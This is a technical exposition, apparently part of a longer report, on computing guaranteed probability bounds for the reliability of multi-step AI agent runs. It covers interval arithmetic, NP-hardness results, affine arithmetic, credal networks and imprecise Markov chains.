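### Boxes around linked quantities

Interval arithmetic can also lose information between steps, even if it evaluates each step exactly. Suppose a step produces two linked numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the overseer passes on a separate range for each. The two ranges describe a rectangular box. If the possible pairs don't fill the box, the next step's input includes pairs that can't occur. The resulting growth in the ranges is called the *wrapping effect*.

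The textbook example is a rotation by 45 degrees. Both $x$ and $y$ start between −1 and 1, which gives a square of width 2. The rotation maps them to $(x-y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x+y)/\sqrt2$. Each variable occurs once in each formula, so interval arithmetic finds the exact range of each new coordinate, from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$. But the true set is a tilted square of the original size, and the upright box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. Each further step rotates the box and encloses it in a new upright one, which multiplies the width by $\sqrt2$ again. After 20 steps the box is $(\sqrt2)^{20}=1{,}024$ times as wide as the original square, while the true square has made two and a half turns and exactly covers its original position.

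Probability intervals needn't widen this much. In the file example, the overseer could pass on one range for "current", $c$, and another for "stale", $s$. The next values are $0.9c+0.8s$ and $0.1c+0.2s$. No coefficient is negative and the coefficients of each variable add up to 1, so the total width of the two ranges stays the same, here 0.4. After 20 steps the range for "current" is [0.71, 1.07]. This is still far too wide, because keeping separate ranges loses the constraint that $c$ and $s$ add up to 1, but it is much narrower than the [0.09, 1] that comes from recomputing $1-p$ at each step. The rotation is worse because it contains a subtraction, and subtracting intervals adds their widths.

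### How hard the exact range is

A. A. Gaganov proved in 1981 that computing the exact range of a polynomial over given intervals is NP-hard. *A bright side of NP-hardness of interval computations* (Traylor and Kreinovich, 1995) gives a slightly modified version of the proof, which starts from the logic problem 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether a list of requirements can all be satisfied together, where each requirement is satisfied if at least one of up to three statements is true.

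The proof gives every true-or-false variable $v_i$ a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1. It replaces $v_i$ with $x_i$ and "not $v_i$" with $1-x_i$, multiplies the numbers within each requirement, and adds up the products. The requirements "$v_1$ or $v_2$" and "$v_1$ or not $v_2$" become

$$x_1x_2+x_1(1-x_2).$$

No product can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if every product contains a factor of 0. A factor of 0 represents a true statement, where $x_i=0$ means that $v_i$ is true. All the requirements can therefore be satisfied together exactly when the polynomial's range includes 0. In the example, the polynomial equals 0 at $x_1=0$. A fast method for finding the range of any polynomial would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

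If the variables are independent and $x_i$ is the probability that $v_i$ is false, the polynomial is the expected number of unsatisfied requirements, the kind of quantity an overseer could well want to bound. The proof requires unknowns that range all the way from 0 to 1, so it doesn't cover step confidences that stay between 0.95 and 0.99. It also requires variables that appear both plain and negated. Otherwise, setting each variable to the value that helps would satisfy every requirement.

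Finding the exact range of a polynomial over intervals is already NP-hard at degree two. Kreinovich's *For Interval Computations, If Absolute-Accuracy Optimization is NP-Hard* credits Stephen Vavasis with the proof. One example is the variance of $n$ numbers, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. If each $x_i$ lies between $-s_i$ and $s_i$ for some whole number $s_i$, the variance can't exceed the average of the $s_i^2$. To reach that value, every $x_i$ must be at one end of its interval and the $x_i$ must add up to 0. This is possible exactly when the $s_i$ can be split into two groups with equal sums, as 1, 2 and 3 can but 1, 2 and 4 can't. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard in general, so finding the maximum variance is too.

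The variance formula uses each variable twice. In *From Single to Double Use Expressions*, Lorkowski concludes that computing an expression's exact range over intervals is easy when each variable occurs once, but NP-hard when variables may occur twice. This may be surprising, because he also shows that the logic problem behind Gaganov's proof stays easy when each variable occurs at most twice.

Linear formulas are easy. If $f=a_0+\sum a_ix_i$, and each $x_i$ has midpoint $m_i$ and half-width $\Delta_i$, the exact range is

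$$f(m_1,\dots,m_n)\;\pm\;\sum_{i}|a_i|\,\Delta_i .$$

The sum of failure probabilities has this form, but solving systems of linear equations with interval coefficients is NP-hard. Kelsey and Kreinovich (2013), in *Solving Interval Linear Systems Is NP-Hard Even When All Inputs Are Known*, show that the problem remains hard when all the uncertain coefficients have equal widths, and *Linear Interval Equations* (1996) proves that it remains hard when a fixed error is accepted. Such equations come up when an agent can loop back to an earlier state, because its chance of finishing from one state then depends on its chances from the others. However, the coefficients in Kelsey and Kreinovich's proof are not transition probabilities, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard for looping runs.

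### Settling for a bound that is too wide

An overseer could accept an interval that is too wide if the excess width had a known bound. Some NP-hard problems, such as choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, have approximation schemes that provide such a bound on the error.

Kreinovich and Kosheleva prove in *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard* that, for every $k>1$, it is NP-hard to find an enclosure at most $k$ times as wide as the exact range. Their proof uses the variance problem again. If the whole numbers $s_i$ can be split into two groups with equal sums, the largest variance is $S$, the average of the $s_i^2$. If they can't, it is lower by at least $1/(4n^2)$. Raising the variance to a large power $N$ magnifies this gap, so the exact range is $[0,S^N]$ in the first case and less than $1/k$ as wide in the second. An enclosure at most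 $k$ times as wide as the exact range would therefore be enough to determine whether an equal split exists.

The resulting polynomials have a very high degree, and Kreinovich and Kosheleva leave open whether quadratics are hard for every $k$. The formula for a long run can also have a high degree, because each step may contribute another factor.

*Estimating the range of a polynomial on an interval with relative accuracy* $\varepsilon$ (Kreinovich and Shary, 2025) proves that this problem is NP-hard for $\varepsilon\le1$ and feasible for $\varepsilon>1$. Previously, hardness was known only for $\varepsilon$ below 1/8. This result and Kreinovich and Kosheleva's theorem must use different measures of accuracy. If relative accuracy meant the excess width divided by the true width, $\varepsilon=2$ would permit an enclosure three times as wide as the exact range, and a fast method for finding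 one would contradict that theorem for $k=3$, unless P equals NP.

A threshold at exactly 1 would make sense if the error at each end is measured relative to the size of the computed bound. Suppose the exact range is [0, 0.02] and the computed one is [0, 1]. The error at the upper end is 0.98, or 98% of the computed bound, even though the computed interval is 50 times as wide as the exact one. On this measure, any sufficiently large bound meets a target above 1. A target of exactly 1 is harder because it requires knowing whether the true endpoint is positive or negative. If this reading is right, the feasible targets are no use to an overseer, because practically meaningless intervals can meet them.

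Kreinovich uses another measure, which requires the error to be either below a fixed amount or small compared with both the true and the computed value. For quadratics, the problem is NP-hard under this measure for every $\varepsilon$, so the threshold can't come from it either.

For run reliability, the natural requirement is a fixed absolute error, such as 0.01. This is also NP-hard for general polynomials, whatever the permitted error, but the size of the error means little there because one can multiply a polynomial by any constant. A probability can't be scaled up like this, and the interval from 0 to 1 is never off by more than 1. The polynomial results therefore don't determine how small an error has to be before bounding a reliability becomes hard. (Exact bounds in credal networks are NP-hard in general as well.)

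These are all worst-case results. In *Review for Computational Complexity and Feasibility of Data Processing and Interval Computations*, Kearfott agrees that general optimisation algorithms take exponential time on a variety of problems, but notes that some run in polynomial time on certain families of practical problems. He also reports that the average case is polynomial in many settings if the input intervals are small, which is encouraging for step confidences between 0.95 and 0.99.

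One practical remedy is to cut the input intervals into pieces, evaluate each piece, and combine the results. Cutting the range for $p$ in the file example into ten pieces narrows [0.68, 1.02] to [0.824, 0.876]. With ten pieces per unknown, this takes ten evaluations for one unknown but $10^{20}$ for 20.

### Keeping track of shared unknowns

*Affine arithmetic* stores each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. In the file example, $p=0.5+0.1e$ and $1-p=0.5-0.1e$, with the same $e$ in both. The two terms of the formula become $0.45+0.09e$ and $0.40-0.08e$. The uncertainty about $p$ mostly cancels when they are added, and the sum, $0.85+0.01e$, gives the exact range, [0.84, 0.86]. Kreinovich and colleagues describe a related method, Eldon Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic, which gets exactly 0 for their example with $x_2=-1$.

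Affine arithmetic also removes the wrapping effect in the rotation example, because it stores the tilted square itself and computes a box only on request. It is exact for any sequence of additions and multiplications by constants.

Multiplying two uncertain quantities is harder because it produces terms such as $e^2$ or $e_1e_2$. The standard rule replaces these terms with a new unknown whose range is wide enough to cover them. For $p(1-p)$ with $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 1], affine arithmetic gives [0, 0.5], and the exact range is [0, 0.25].

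Affine arithmetic can give wider bounds than plain interval arithmetic. In the running example, each factor is $0.97+0.02e_t$ with its own $e_t$, so the factors share no unknowns that could tighten the result. The standard multiplication rule makes the result symmetric around $0.97^{20}$, about 0.544, and gives [0.270, 0.818], while plain interval arithmetic gives the exact [0.358, 0.818]. Both intervals are sound, so a program can compute both and keep the overlap. Each multiplication adds an unknown, and later operations must update all the earlier ones, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Merging old unknowns saves time but discards the links between them.

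A *Taylor model* keeps the higher powers up to a chosen degree and puts the rest into a *remainder interval*. With degree two, it represents $p(1-p)$ exactly as $0.25-0.25e^2$, so the range [0, 0.25] is easy to see.

The method is sound because it includes the remainder interval. Traylor and Kreinovich discuss the common shortcut of keeping only the linear terms. For $x_1^2+x_1x_2$, with both variables between 0.8 and 1.2, the shortcut gives [1.2, 2.8], while the exact range is [1.28, 2.88]. The shortcut's lower bound is safe, but its upper bound is too low, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

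The amount of computation a Taylor model needs depends on its number of coefficients. A polynomial in 20 unknowns has up to 231 coefficients at degree two, 1,771 at degree three and 53,130 at degree five. To get a final interval, the program must also find the polynomial's range, which is Gaganov's problem again. In practice, it computes another outer bound instead, which is often much tighter because terms have already cancelled.

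### Naming the unknown choices

The same difficulty arises when an overseer describes a run as a program with branches instead of a formula with unknown numbers. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to decide which of two configuration files to send to a server. The server accepts exactly one of them, and nobody has any information about which, so the agent succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. But if the overseer analyses the branches separately, the success probability could be anything from 0 to 1 after heads, and likewise after tails. Averaging the two intervals gives 0 to 1, which would be right if each file went to a different server and nothing was known about either server.

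*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) addresses this using a small programming language with two sources of uncertainty. One command tosses a fair coin. The other makes a *Knightian* choice, named after the economist Frank Knight, by drawing a ball labelled true or false from an urn whose contents are completely unknown.

In the paper's main example, a program tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of true and false balls. If the ball says true, the outcome is red. Otherwise it is green after heads and blue after tails. A second program is the same except that it uses a separate urn for each side of the coin. Green and blue always have equal probability with one urn, but not necessarily with two. The lower and upper probabilities of every event are the same in both programs, so intervals for separate events don't distinguish them,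 but the difference can affect later steps. If the next step always succeeds after green, never after blue, and half the time after red, its success probability is exactly 1/2 with one urn and anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4 with two.

Liell-Cock and Staton want two ordinary rules of programming to hold. The first is that commands that don't use each other's results can be swapped, and commands whose results are unused can be dropped. The second is that a command that occurs in both branches of an if-statement can be moved in front of it. They show that these rules together turn the one-urn program into the two-urn program, so a system that obeys both rules can't distinguish the programs without further labels. Under the usual approach, which combines credal sets step by step, commands can't be freely reordered.

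They solve this by naming each Knightian choice. Draws use the same urn exactly when they have the same name. A program with named choices specifies one probability distribution for each way of settling those choices, and mixing these distributions in all possible proportions recovers the credal set. They prove that the credal set for two programs run in sequence always lies inside the one from the step-by-step approach, and is sometimes strictly smaller. They also prove that the names are not redundant, since treating any more programs as equal would break either the programming rules or the connection to credal sets.

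The names help tighten the intervals but don't speed up the computation. A step confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 corresponds to a named choice between a coin that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 99% of the time. Twenty such steps with separate names have $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of choices, each with its own distribution, and an exhaustive search would go through the same combinations.

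Someone must also decide which unknowns are the same, and a mistake can make the guaranteed reliability too high. In the configuration example, giving two different servers the same name would produce a guarantee of 1/2 when the true lower bound is 0. Giving every choice its own name avoids this error but brings back the wide intervals. The theory also covers only finitely many outcomes, and Liell-Cock and Staton leave programs that can make an unlimited number of Knightian choices to future work. One such program is an agent that retries until it succeeds, with a new unknown at each attempt.

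## Chains whose exact bounds are quick to compute

For some runs, a computer can find the exact interval with a few operations per step instead of searching every combination of extreme distributions. Whether this works depends on how the steps are linked and which definition of independence is used for probabilities given as ranges.

### Two kinds of independence

A *credal network* is a Bayesian network whose local probabilities are credal sets. Each variable has arrows from its *parents*, the variables that directly influence it, and has a separate credal set for each combination of their values. Missing arrows express independence, in that once the parents' values are known, only the variable's descendants can give more information about it.

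Independence has one standard meaning for precise probabilities but two common ones for credal sets. *Strong independence* means that two variables are independent in the ordinary sense under every extreme distribution of the credal set. *Epistemic irrelevance* means that learning the value of one variable does not change the set of beliefs about another.

Mauá and colleagues show the difference in a network with three variables, based on an example by the statistician Peter Walley. The first two could be checks on an agent's work, each of which passes with probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The third records whether the checks agree. Under strong independence, they agree with probability

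$$p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

which ranges from 1/2, when either check passes half the time, to 0.52, when both pass 60% of the time. Under epistemic irrelevance, the same inputs give the interval from 5/11 to 5/9, or about 0.455 to 0.556. At the upper end, the first check passes with probability 0.6 if the second passes, and 0.5 if the second fails. The second result is informative about the first, but it never moves the probability outside the original range, so the set of beliefs stays the same. The correlation between the checks is 0.1 at this end and −0.1 at the other.

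Strong independence suits a situation with one true Bayesian network whose probabilities nobody knows exactly. *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets* (De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010) argues that an expert's beliefs may not correspond to any such precise network, and that assuming strong independence can then lead to overconfident conclusions. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (De Bock, 2017) describes epistemic irrelevance, the weaker concept, as a relaxed form of independence that allows mild correlation.

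The weaker concept seems to fit agents better, because an agent's success rate at a step probably depends on details of the history that nobody recorded. Under this concept, an overseer has to claim only that the rate stays between 0.95 and 0.99 whatever happened before. Every survival factor then lies in that range, so the running example's interval is again 0.358 to 0.818. Strong independence gives the same interval, so the choice of concept doesn't change the bounds on the probability that all 20 steps succeed, although it does change the bounds on the probability that two checks agree.

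### Working backwards from the end of the run

An *imprecise Markov chain* describes a run as a sequence of states. Each state has a credal set for the next state, and this set doesn't depend on earlier states. The true probabilities may depend on the whole history as long as they stay inside the set.

Suppose an agent is editing code. Each step keeps working code working with probability between 0.95 and 0.99, and repairs broken code with probability between 0.3 and 0.5. What is the smallest possible probability that the code works after 20 steps?

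To answer such questions, de Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008), in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour*, start at the end of the run. A good final state has value 1 and a bad one has value 0. With one step left, the worst distribution for good code keeps it good with probability 0.95, so its value is 0.95. The worst distribution for bad code repairs it with probability 0.3, so its value is 0.3. With two steps left, the worst value for good code is

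$$0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.3=0.9175,$$

and for bad code it is $0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.3=0.495$. The general rule for $k$ remaining steps is

$$V_k(x)=\min_{q\in Q(x)}\;\sum_{y} q(y)\,V_{k-1}(y),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the credal set for the state that follows $x$. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the upper bound.

| Steps left | Lower, from good | Lower, from bad | Upper, from good | Upper, from bad |
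|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.300 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.495 | 0.985 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.622 | 0.983 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 0.859 | 0.846 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 20 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

This finds the true minimum without considering every history, because the worst choice at step 12 doesn't need to depend on what happened at step 3. The value of a state is an average of the values that can follow it, with weights that are never negative, so lowering a later value can't raise the average. The credal sets are also separate, so picking a distribution for one state at one step leaves all the other choices open (a condition called *separately specified rows*). The worst overall plan can therefore use the worst continuation from every state. The remaining problem is the same for all histories that lead to the same state at the same step, so one optimisation covers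 them all.

*A Recursive Algorithm for Computing Inferences in Imprecise Markov Chains* (T'Joens, Krak and colleagues, 2019) shows how many fewer optimisation problems the recursion has to solve. For two states and 20 points in time, a program that treats every history separately solves $2^{20}-1$ small problems, while the recursion solves at most $2\times19\times2=76$ for both bounds together. Each problem is a choice between the ends of an interval when there are two states, and usually a small linear program when there are more.

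The recursion also works for questions about more than the final state. T'Joens and colleagues show that it covers sums and products of quantities that each depend on the state at one time, such as the expected number of steps at which the code is broken or the probability that it never breaks. It also covers the probability of reaching some state within a time limit. Other questions may require a larger state. For example, to find the probability that the code is broken for at least five steps, one can add a counter that runs from 0 to 5, which multiplies the number of states by six.

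Working backwards avoids the widening caused by passing intervals forwards. In the earlier example of a file copy that could go stale, 20 rounds of interval arithmetic gave [0.09, 1]. Going backwards, the values for a current and a stale copy are 0.9 and 0.8 with one step left, 0.89 and 0.88 with two, and 0.889 and 0.888 with three. They soon become practically equal, so the uncertain starting probability barely affects the result. A program that works this way stores one number for each state and never has to bound linked quantities with separate intervals. However, every new question needs a new pass.

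If the credal sets are not separate, the recursion still gives an outer bound, but the bound may be wider than necessary. Suppose an agent flips a setting at each step with the same unknown probability $p$, between 0.4 and 0.6. After two steps, the setting is back at its original value with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.52. The recursion gives 0.4 to 0.6 because it allows a different flip probability for each value of the setting. In the coding example, this freedom does not widen the bounds, because the worst distributions are the same at every step and a chain with fixed rates reaches each bound.

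### What happens in long runs

Each limit in the table is the long-run share of good states, at which code goes bad as often as the agent repairs it. If good code breaks with probability 0.05 and the agent repairs bad code with probability 0.3, that share is $0.3/(0.3+0.05)$, or about 0.857. The most favourable rates give $0.5/(0.5+0.01)$, or about 0.980.

Without recovery, the chain is the same as the running example, and after 500 steps even its upper bound, $0.99^{500}$, is below 0.01. Recovery matters more for long runs than modestly lowering the error rate, because without recovery any fixed error rate eventually brings reliability close to zero.

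De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur prove a version of the ergodicity results for ordinary Markov chains. They show that the bounds converge to limits that don't depend on the starting state if two conditions hold. First, there must be a group of states that remain possible from every starting state at all sufficiently late times. Second, every state outside this group must have a positive lower probability of eventually leading into it. Both versions of the coding example meet these conditions. Without recovery, the group contains only the bad state, and good code breaks with probability at least 0.01 at each step. If the probability of good code staying good ranged from 0.95 to 1 instead, good code might never break, and the bounds would always depend on the starting state.

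Bounds can converge and still be too wide to be useful. De Cooman and colleagues consider a system that switches between two states at every step, except that with some small probability anything may happen. However small this probability is, the bounds for being in either state eventually become 0 and 1. If the system instead picks one of the two states at random at each step, with a 10% chance that anything may happen, the limits are 0.45 and 0.55. Small disturbances add up in the first system because switching preserves the effect of earlier states, whereas a random pick removes it. Code with recovery is in between, since the influence of its starting state shrinks by at least 31% per step.

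The 0.857 is a lower bound on the probability that the code is good at the end. The lower bound on the probability that it was good throughout is still 0.358. This difference matters if a bad intermediate state can lead to lasting damage, such as a deleted database. Suppose the agent may do irreparable damage with probability up to 0.02 in each step from a bad state. The lower bound on ending in the good state, starting from good code, is then still 0.824 after 20 steps but only 0.057 after 1,000, so a short test may barely reveal a risk that can dominate a long deployment.

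### Runs that can loop

Some runs have no fixed length. Suppose an agent keeps trying to log in to a server. Each attempt succeeds with probability between 0.3 and 0.5, locks the account with probability between 0.01 and 0.02, and otherwise leads to another attempt. The agent eventually gets in with probability at least $0.3/(0.3+0.02)$, about 0.94, and at most $0.5/(0.5+0.01)$, about 0.98.

*Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that solves such problems for chains with many states. The algorithm picks one distribution for each state and solves the linear equations for the resulting precise chain. It then switches to the distributions that are worst given this solution, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the paper's experiments, this took far fewer rounds than the proven worst-case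 bound.

If the extreme distributions are listed for looping runs with separate credal sets, finding the worst probability of reaching a goal is a standard Markov decision process problem, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. The hardness of general interval linear equations does not carry over to these runs.

The bounds are also the same whether or not the login rates stay constant. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) cites a theorem by Krak and colleagues that the lower and upper probabilities of ever reaching a target don't change when the rates may vary over time and depend on the history. The theorem applies to closed, convex credal sets specified separately for each state. It covers an agent that retries with a new unknown success rate at every attempt, a case that Liell-Cock and Staton left for future work in their theory.

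### Evidence, branches and choices

An overseer often has evidence gathered during the run, such as test results, and wants to know whether the work is good now. A *hidden Markov model* represents this as a chain of unobserved states, each with an observation that depends on it. In the imprecise version, credal sets replace the local probabilities. Mauá and colleagues prove that strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same bounds for the last hidden state, given any observations up to that point, and that computing these bounds takes polynomial time.

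In the coding example, suppose good code passes its tests with probability 0.9 to 0.95 and bad code with probability 0.1 to 0.3. Before any test, the long-run probability that the code is good is between 0.857 and 0.980. A pass raises this range to 0.947 to 0.998, and a failure lowers it to 0.25 to 0.877. The range after a failure is very wide because the overseer doesn't know exactly how rare bad code was beforehand or how often good code fails. These bounds are exact, so only better information about the code or the tests could narrow them.

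Later evidence about an earlier part of the run is harder to handle. In another example by Mauá and colleagues, an observation at the second state of a hidden Markov model is evidence about an observation at the first. The lower bound is 4/7 under strong independence but 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance, so an overseer who accepts any lower bound above 1/2 would accept only under strong independence. Mauá and colleagues leave open how hard such bounds are to compute under strong independence when the model's variables have more than two values.

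Some networks with branches are also easy:

- **Polytrees with binary variables.** A polytree has at most one path between any two variables when one ignores the direction of the arrows. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's *2U* algorithm (1998) finds exact bounds under strong independence in polynomial time, with or without evidence. It depends on every variable having only two values, so that an interval describes a credal set completely. The example of the two checks is a network of this kind.
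- **Trees without evidence.** In a tree, every variable has at most one parent. If there is no evidence, only the ancestors of the variable in question matter, and they form a chain. Both independence concepts then give the same bounds.
- **Trees with evidence, under epistemic irrelevance.** The algorithm in *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets* passes messages between neighbouring variables and finds exact bounds in time proportional to the number of variables. Under strong independence, the same task is NP-hard.

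The last case is quick to compute even though epistemic irrelevance allows more distributions than strong independence. The worst distribution for a variable may depend on more of the other variables, so the algorithm can optimise different parts of the tree separately, whereas strong independence requires the same choice to serve several purposes at once. For networks that aren't trees, De Bock gives a general method that uses linear programs whose size grows exponentially with the network. He also shows how to break some of these networks into smaller problems.

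The backward recursion also extends to decisions. In a *robust Markov decision process*, someone chooses an action in each state, and each action has its own credal set for the next state. If the distribution in one set doesn't restrict those in the others, one can find the action with the best worst case at each step and pass that worst-case value back to the step before. Suppose a stuck agent can retry, which works with probability 0.6 to 0.9, or ask a person, which works with probability 0.7 to 0.75. The recursion selects asking because its worst case is 0.7, against 0.6 for retrying, even though retrying has the higher midpoint.

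### An agent's state is its history

All these methods are fast if the number of states is small. But whether the code is good or bad does not by itself determine what a language-model agent will do next, because the model's output depends on everything in its context, including old error messages and abandoned plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agent behaviour, includes the task state, the memory and the history of tool calls in an agent's state.

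Formally, this can still be a finite Markov chain, and *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes a language model's text generation as one. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) allows about $10^{4699}$ different contexts of 1,000 tokens. Even if an overseer records only whether each step went right or wrong, the number of possible histories doubles with each step, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states takes time exponential in the length of the run.

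The practical solution is to merge states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that groups an agent's steps by features such as the tool used, whether the step was a retry, and the error code. It counts the transitions between groups and fits a Markov chain with added end states for success and failure. It then tests whether knowing the previous group as well as the current one helps to predict the next, and whether the chain predicts how soon runs succeed. On seven simulated agent frameworks, chains fitted to half of the runs predicted the probability of success within a given number of steps to within 0.053 of the rate observed in the other half. The paper leaves tests on real agent runs from standard benchmarks for later work.

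The program also reports intervals for the fitted probabilities, but these assume the merged chain is correct and cover only the error from having a limited number of runs. *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that merging the states of a Markov chain rarely produces another Markov chain. Two histories in the same group can have different probabilities of later outcomes, and passing a statistical test doesn't guarantee that the difference is negligible.

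Credal sets allow states to be merged soundly. In *Computing Inferences for Large-Scale Continuous-Time Markov Chains by Combining Lumping with Imprecision*, Erreygers and De Bock (2018) give each group of states a range that covers the transition rates of all its members. At each point, the calculation uses the worst member of the group. The bounds are guaranteed to contain the exact answer for the detailed chain, even though the merged process is not Markov. The method is for continuous-time chains, but the same argument works in discrete time.

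The range from 0.95 to 0.99 could come from merging. Suppose steps succeed with probability 0.99 on well-tested code and 0.95 on untested code, and the agent alternates between them. The exact reliability of 20 steps is $0.95^{10}\times0.99^{10}$, about 0.541. If an overseer merges the two kinds of step, the interval becomes 0.358 to 0.818, because the merged chain allows a run entirely on untested code.

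How much merging states widens the bounds depends on which states are grouped together. Erreygers and De Bock tested their method on a model of customers queuing for several servers. The exact mean queue length was 1.2734, and their bounds were 1.2664 and 1.2802, much tighter than the 1.2507 and 1.3859 from an earlier method. They warn against merging all states that give the same answer to the question at hand, since this can leave too few groups and make the bounds too imprecise. An agent model merged this way would have only two states, "good" and "bad".

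They also start from a detailed chain with exactly known rates, which nobody has for a language-model agent. An overseer would have to find the worst step in each group from logs, where averages are easier to get. Suppose 90% of the steps in a group succeed with probability 0.99 and the other 10% with probability 0.80. The average is 0.971, which is within the range from 0.95 to 0.99. But a sound range has to start at 0.80, which lowers the lower bound on success over 20 steps without recovery from 0.358 to 0.012. The bound stays at 0.012 however rare the difficult steps are, unless the overseer splits the group or can limit how often those steps occur.

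Splitting groups makes the bounds tighter but requires more data. For chains with around 100 groups, the shortage of data becomes a problem long before the computation does. With 100 groups, the recursion for 20 points in time needs at most 3,800 small optimisations, which a computer can do easily. But there are 10,000 possible transitions between the groups, and 300 runs of 20 steps contain only 5,700 observed transitions.

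## Chains whose exact bounds are intractable

Working backwards through a run is fast because each state has its own credal set, so the worst distribution for working code can be chosen separately from the worst one for broken code. Many unknowns affect both states at once. For example, a server has either the old or the new version of a library, and the same version may make a step riskier in one state and safer in the other. Finding the exact bound then requires weighing these effects against each other, which can be NP-hard even in a network that is little more than a chain.

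### A chain that splits a list of numbers

Mauá and colleagues prove this with a chain of three-valued states, which can represent an agent making a series of changes to a web service. At the start, the service runs on database A, runs on database B, or is down, each with probability 1/3. Each change threatens the service on exactly one of the two databases, but nobody knows which. If change $i$ threatens the database in use, the service survives with probability $2^{-v_i}$. Otherwise the change is harmless. Once the service is down, it stays down. The overseer wants to know the upper probability that it is down at the end.

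Each new state's parents are the previous state and a yes-or-no input whose credal set is vacuous. All other probabilities in the network are precise.

Now take any list of positive whole numbers $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and let $v_i=z_i/z$, where $z$ is half the sum of the list. The exponents then add up to 2. If the exponents of the changes that threaten A add up to $S$, the service survives with probability $a=2^{-S}$ on A and $b=2^{-(2-S)}$ on B, so

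$$P(\text{down at the end})=1-\frac{a+b}{3}.$$

The product $ab$ is always 1/4. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the probability of being down reaches its maximum of 2/3 only if $a=b=1/2$. This requires $S=1$, meaning the numbers for A have the same total as the numbers for B. So the upper probability is 2/3 if the list splits into two groups with equal sums, and smaller if it doesn't. Deciding whether a list splits this way is the PARTITION problem, which also made the maximum variance hard to compute.

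| List | Numbers for A | Numbers for B | Survives on A | Survives on B | Down at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.6667 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2, 3 | 0.794 | 0.315 | 0.6304 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 3 | 0.574 | 0.435 | 0.6635 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 3 | 0.758 | 0.330 | 0.6374 |

The list 1, 2, 3 splits, so its upper probability is 2/3. The list 1, 1, 3 doesn't, and the most even division, 2 against 3, gives about 0.6635. If a list doesn't split, the two totals differ by at least 1, which keeps the upper probability at least $0.02/z^2$ below 2/3. A polynomial-time method for exact bounds would therefore solve PARTITION in polynomial time. (Most of the numbers $2^{-v_i}$ are irrational, but Mauá and colleagues show that rounding them to a manageable number of digits preserves the gap.)

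The individual steps needn't look unusual. With 200 changes the exponents average 0.01, so a typical change has about a 0.7% chance of bringing down a threatened service. Mauá and colleagues also prove that the problem remains NP-hard if no probability in the network is zero, and that it is NP-hard under both strong independence and epistemic irrelevance.

The backward recursion still gives a sound bound here if it treats the states separately. Every change can then threaten A and B at once, so the service survives with probability 1/4 on either database and the bound is 5/6. This bound takes almost no time to compute, but it is the same for every list.

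The difficulty comes from having two states in which the service is up. If the service could only be up or down, one number would describe its situation, and a program would need to keep only the smallest and largest values of that number after each step. With two up states, the program has to keep pairs $(a,b)$. All the possible pairs after a given step have the same product, so none is lower than another in both numbers, and any of them might lead to the worst case. For the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the number of pairs doubles with every step.

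Exact bounds can still be easy to compute for long chains. If 200 numbers are all below 1,000, every subset sums to less than 200,000, so a program can record which sums are reachable. PARTITION is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and then the gap below 2/3 can be extremely small.

### Observations that could point either way

In a tree, no variable has two parents, so a step can't combine the previous state with an unknown input. But observations make exact bounds hard to compute again. Mauá and colleagues' second hardness theorem shows that computing them in trees with evidence is NP-hard under strong independence, even if one variable has three values and all the others have two.

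Suppose a failure has three equally likely causes. An agent runs several checks but sees only a status light for each, and every light is green. The probability of each check's result is known precisely for every cause, but the probability of a green light given either result may be anywhere from almost 0 to 1. The problem is to find the highest probability the third cause can have, given the green lights.

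In the extreme case for cause 3, each green light reveals one particular result of its check. One result favours cause 1 over cause 2 by a factor of $2^{v_i}$, and the other favours cause 2 by the same factor. Under cause 3, both results are equally likely. Cause 3 becomes most probable when the evidence for the first two causes balances as evenly as possible, and finding that balance is the PARTITION problem again. For the list 1, 2, 3, the upper probability of cause 3 is about 0.354, only slightly above the initial 1/3.

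Under epistemic irrelevance, the upper probability is quick to compute, but it is almost 1, which is much less informative than the answer to the harder problem. It is this high because, under irrelevance, a green light may depend directly on the cause, so it can be certain under cause 3 and nearly impossible under the other two.

### How the difficulty depends on the network

Network shape matters mainly through *treewidth*, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. To find it, we link every pair of parents that share a child, ignore the direction of the arrows, and cover the network with overlapping groups of variables. Every link must lie inside a group, and the groups must be arranged in a tree so that those containing any given variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the cover that makes that group as small as possible. An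 ordinary chain has treewidth 1. The web service has treewidth 2, because each step involves the old state, the input and the new state. If each of 20 steps depends directly on all earlier ones, the treewidth is 19.

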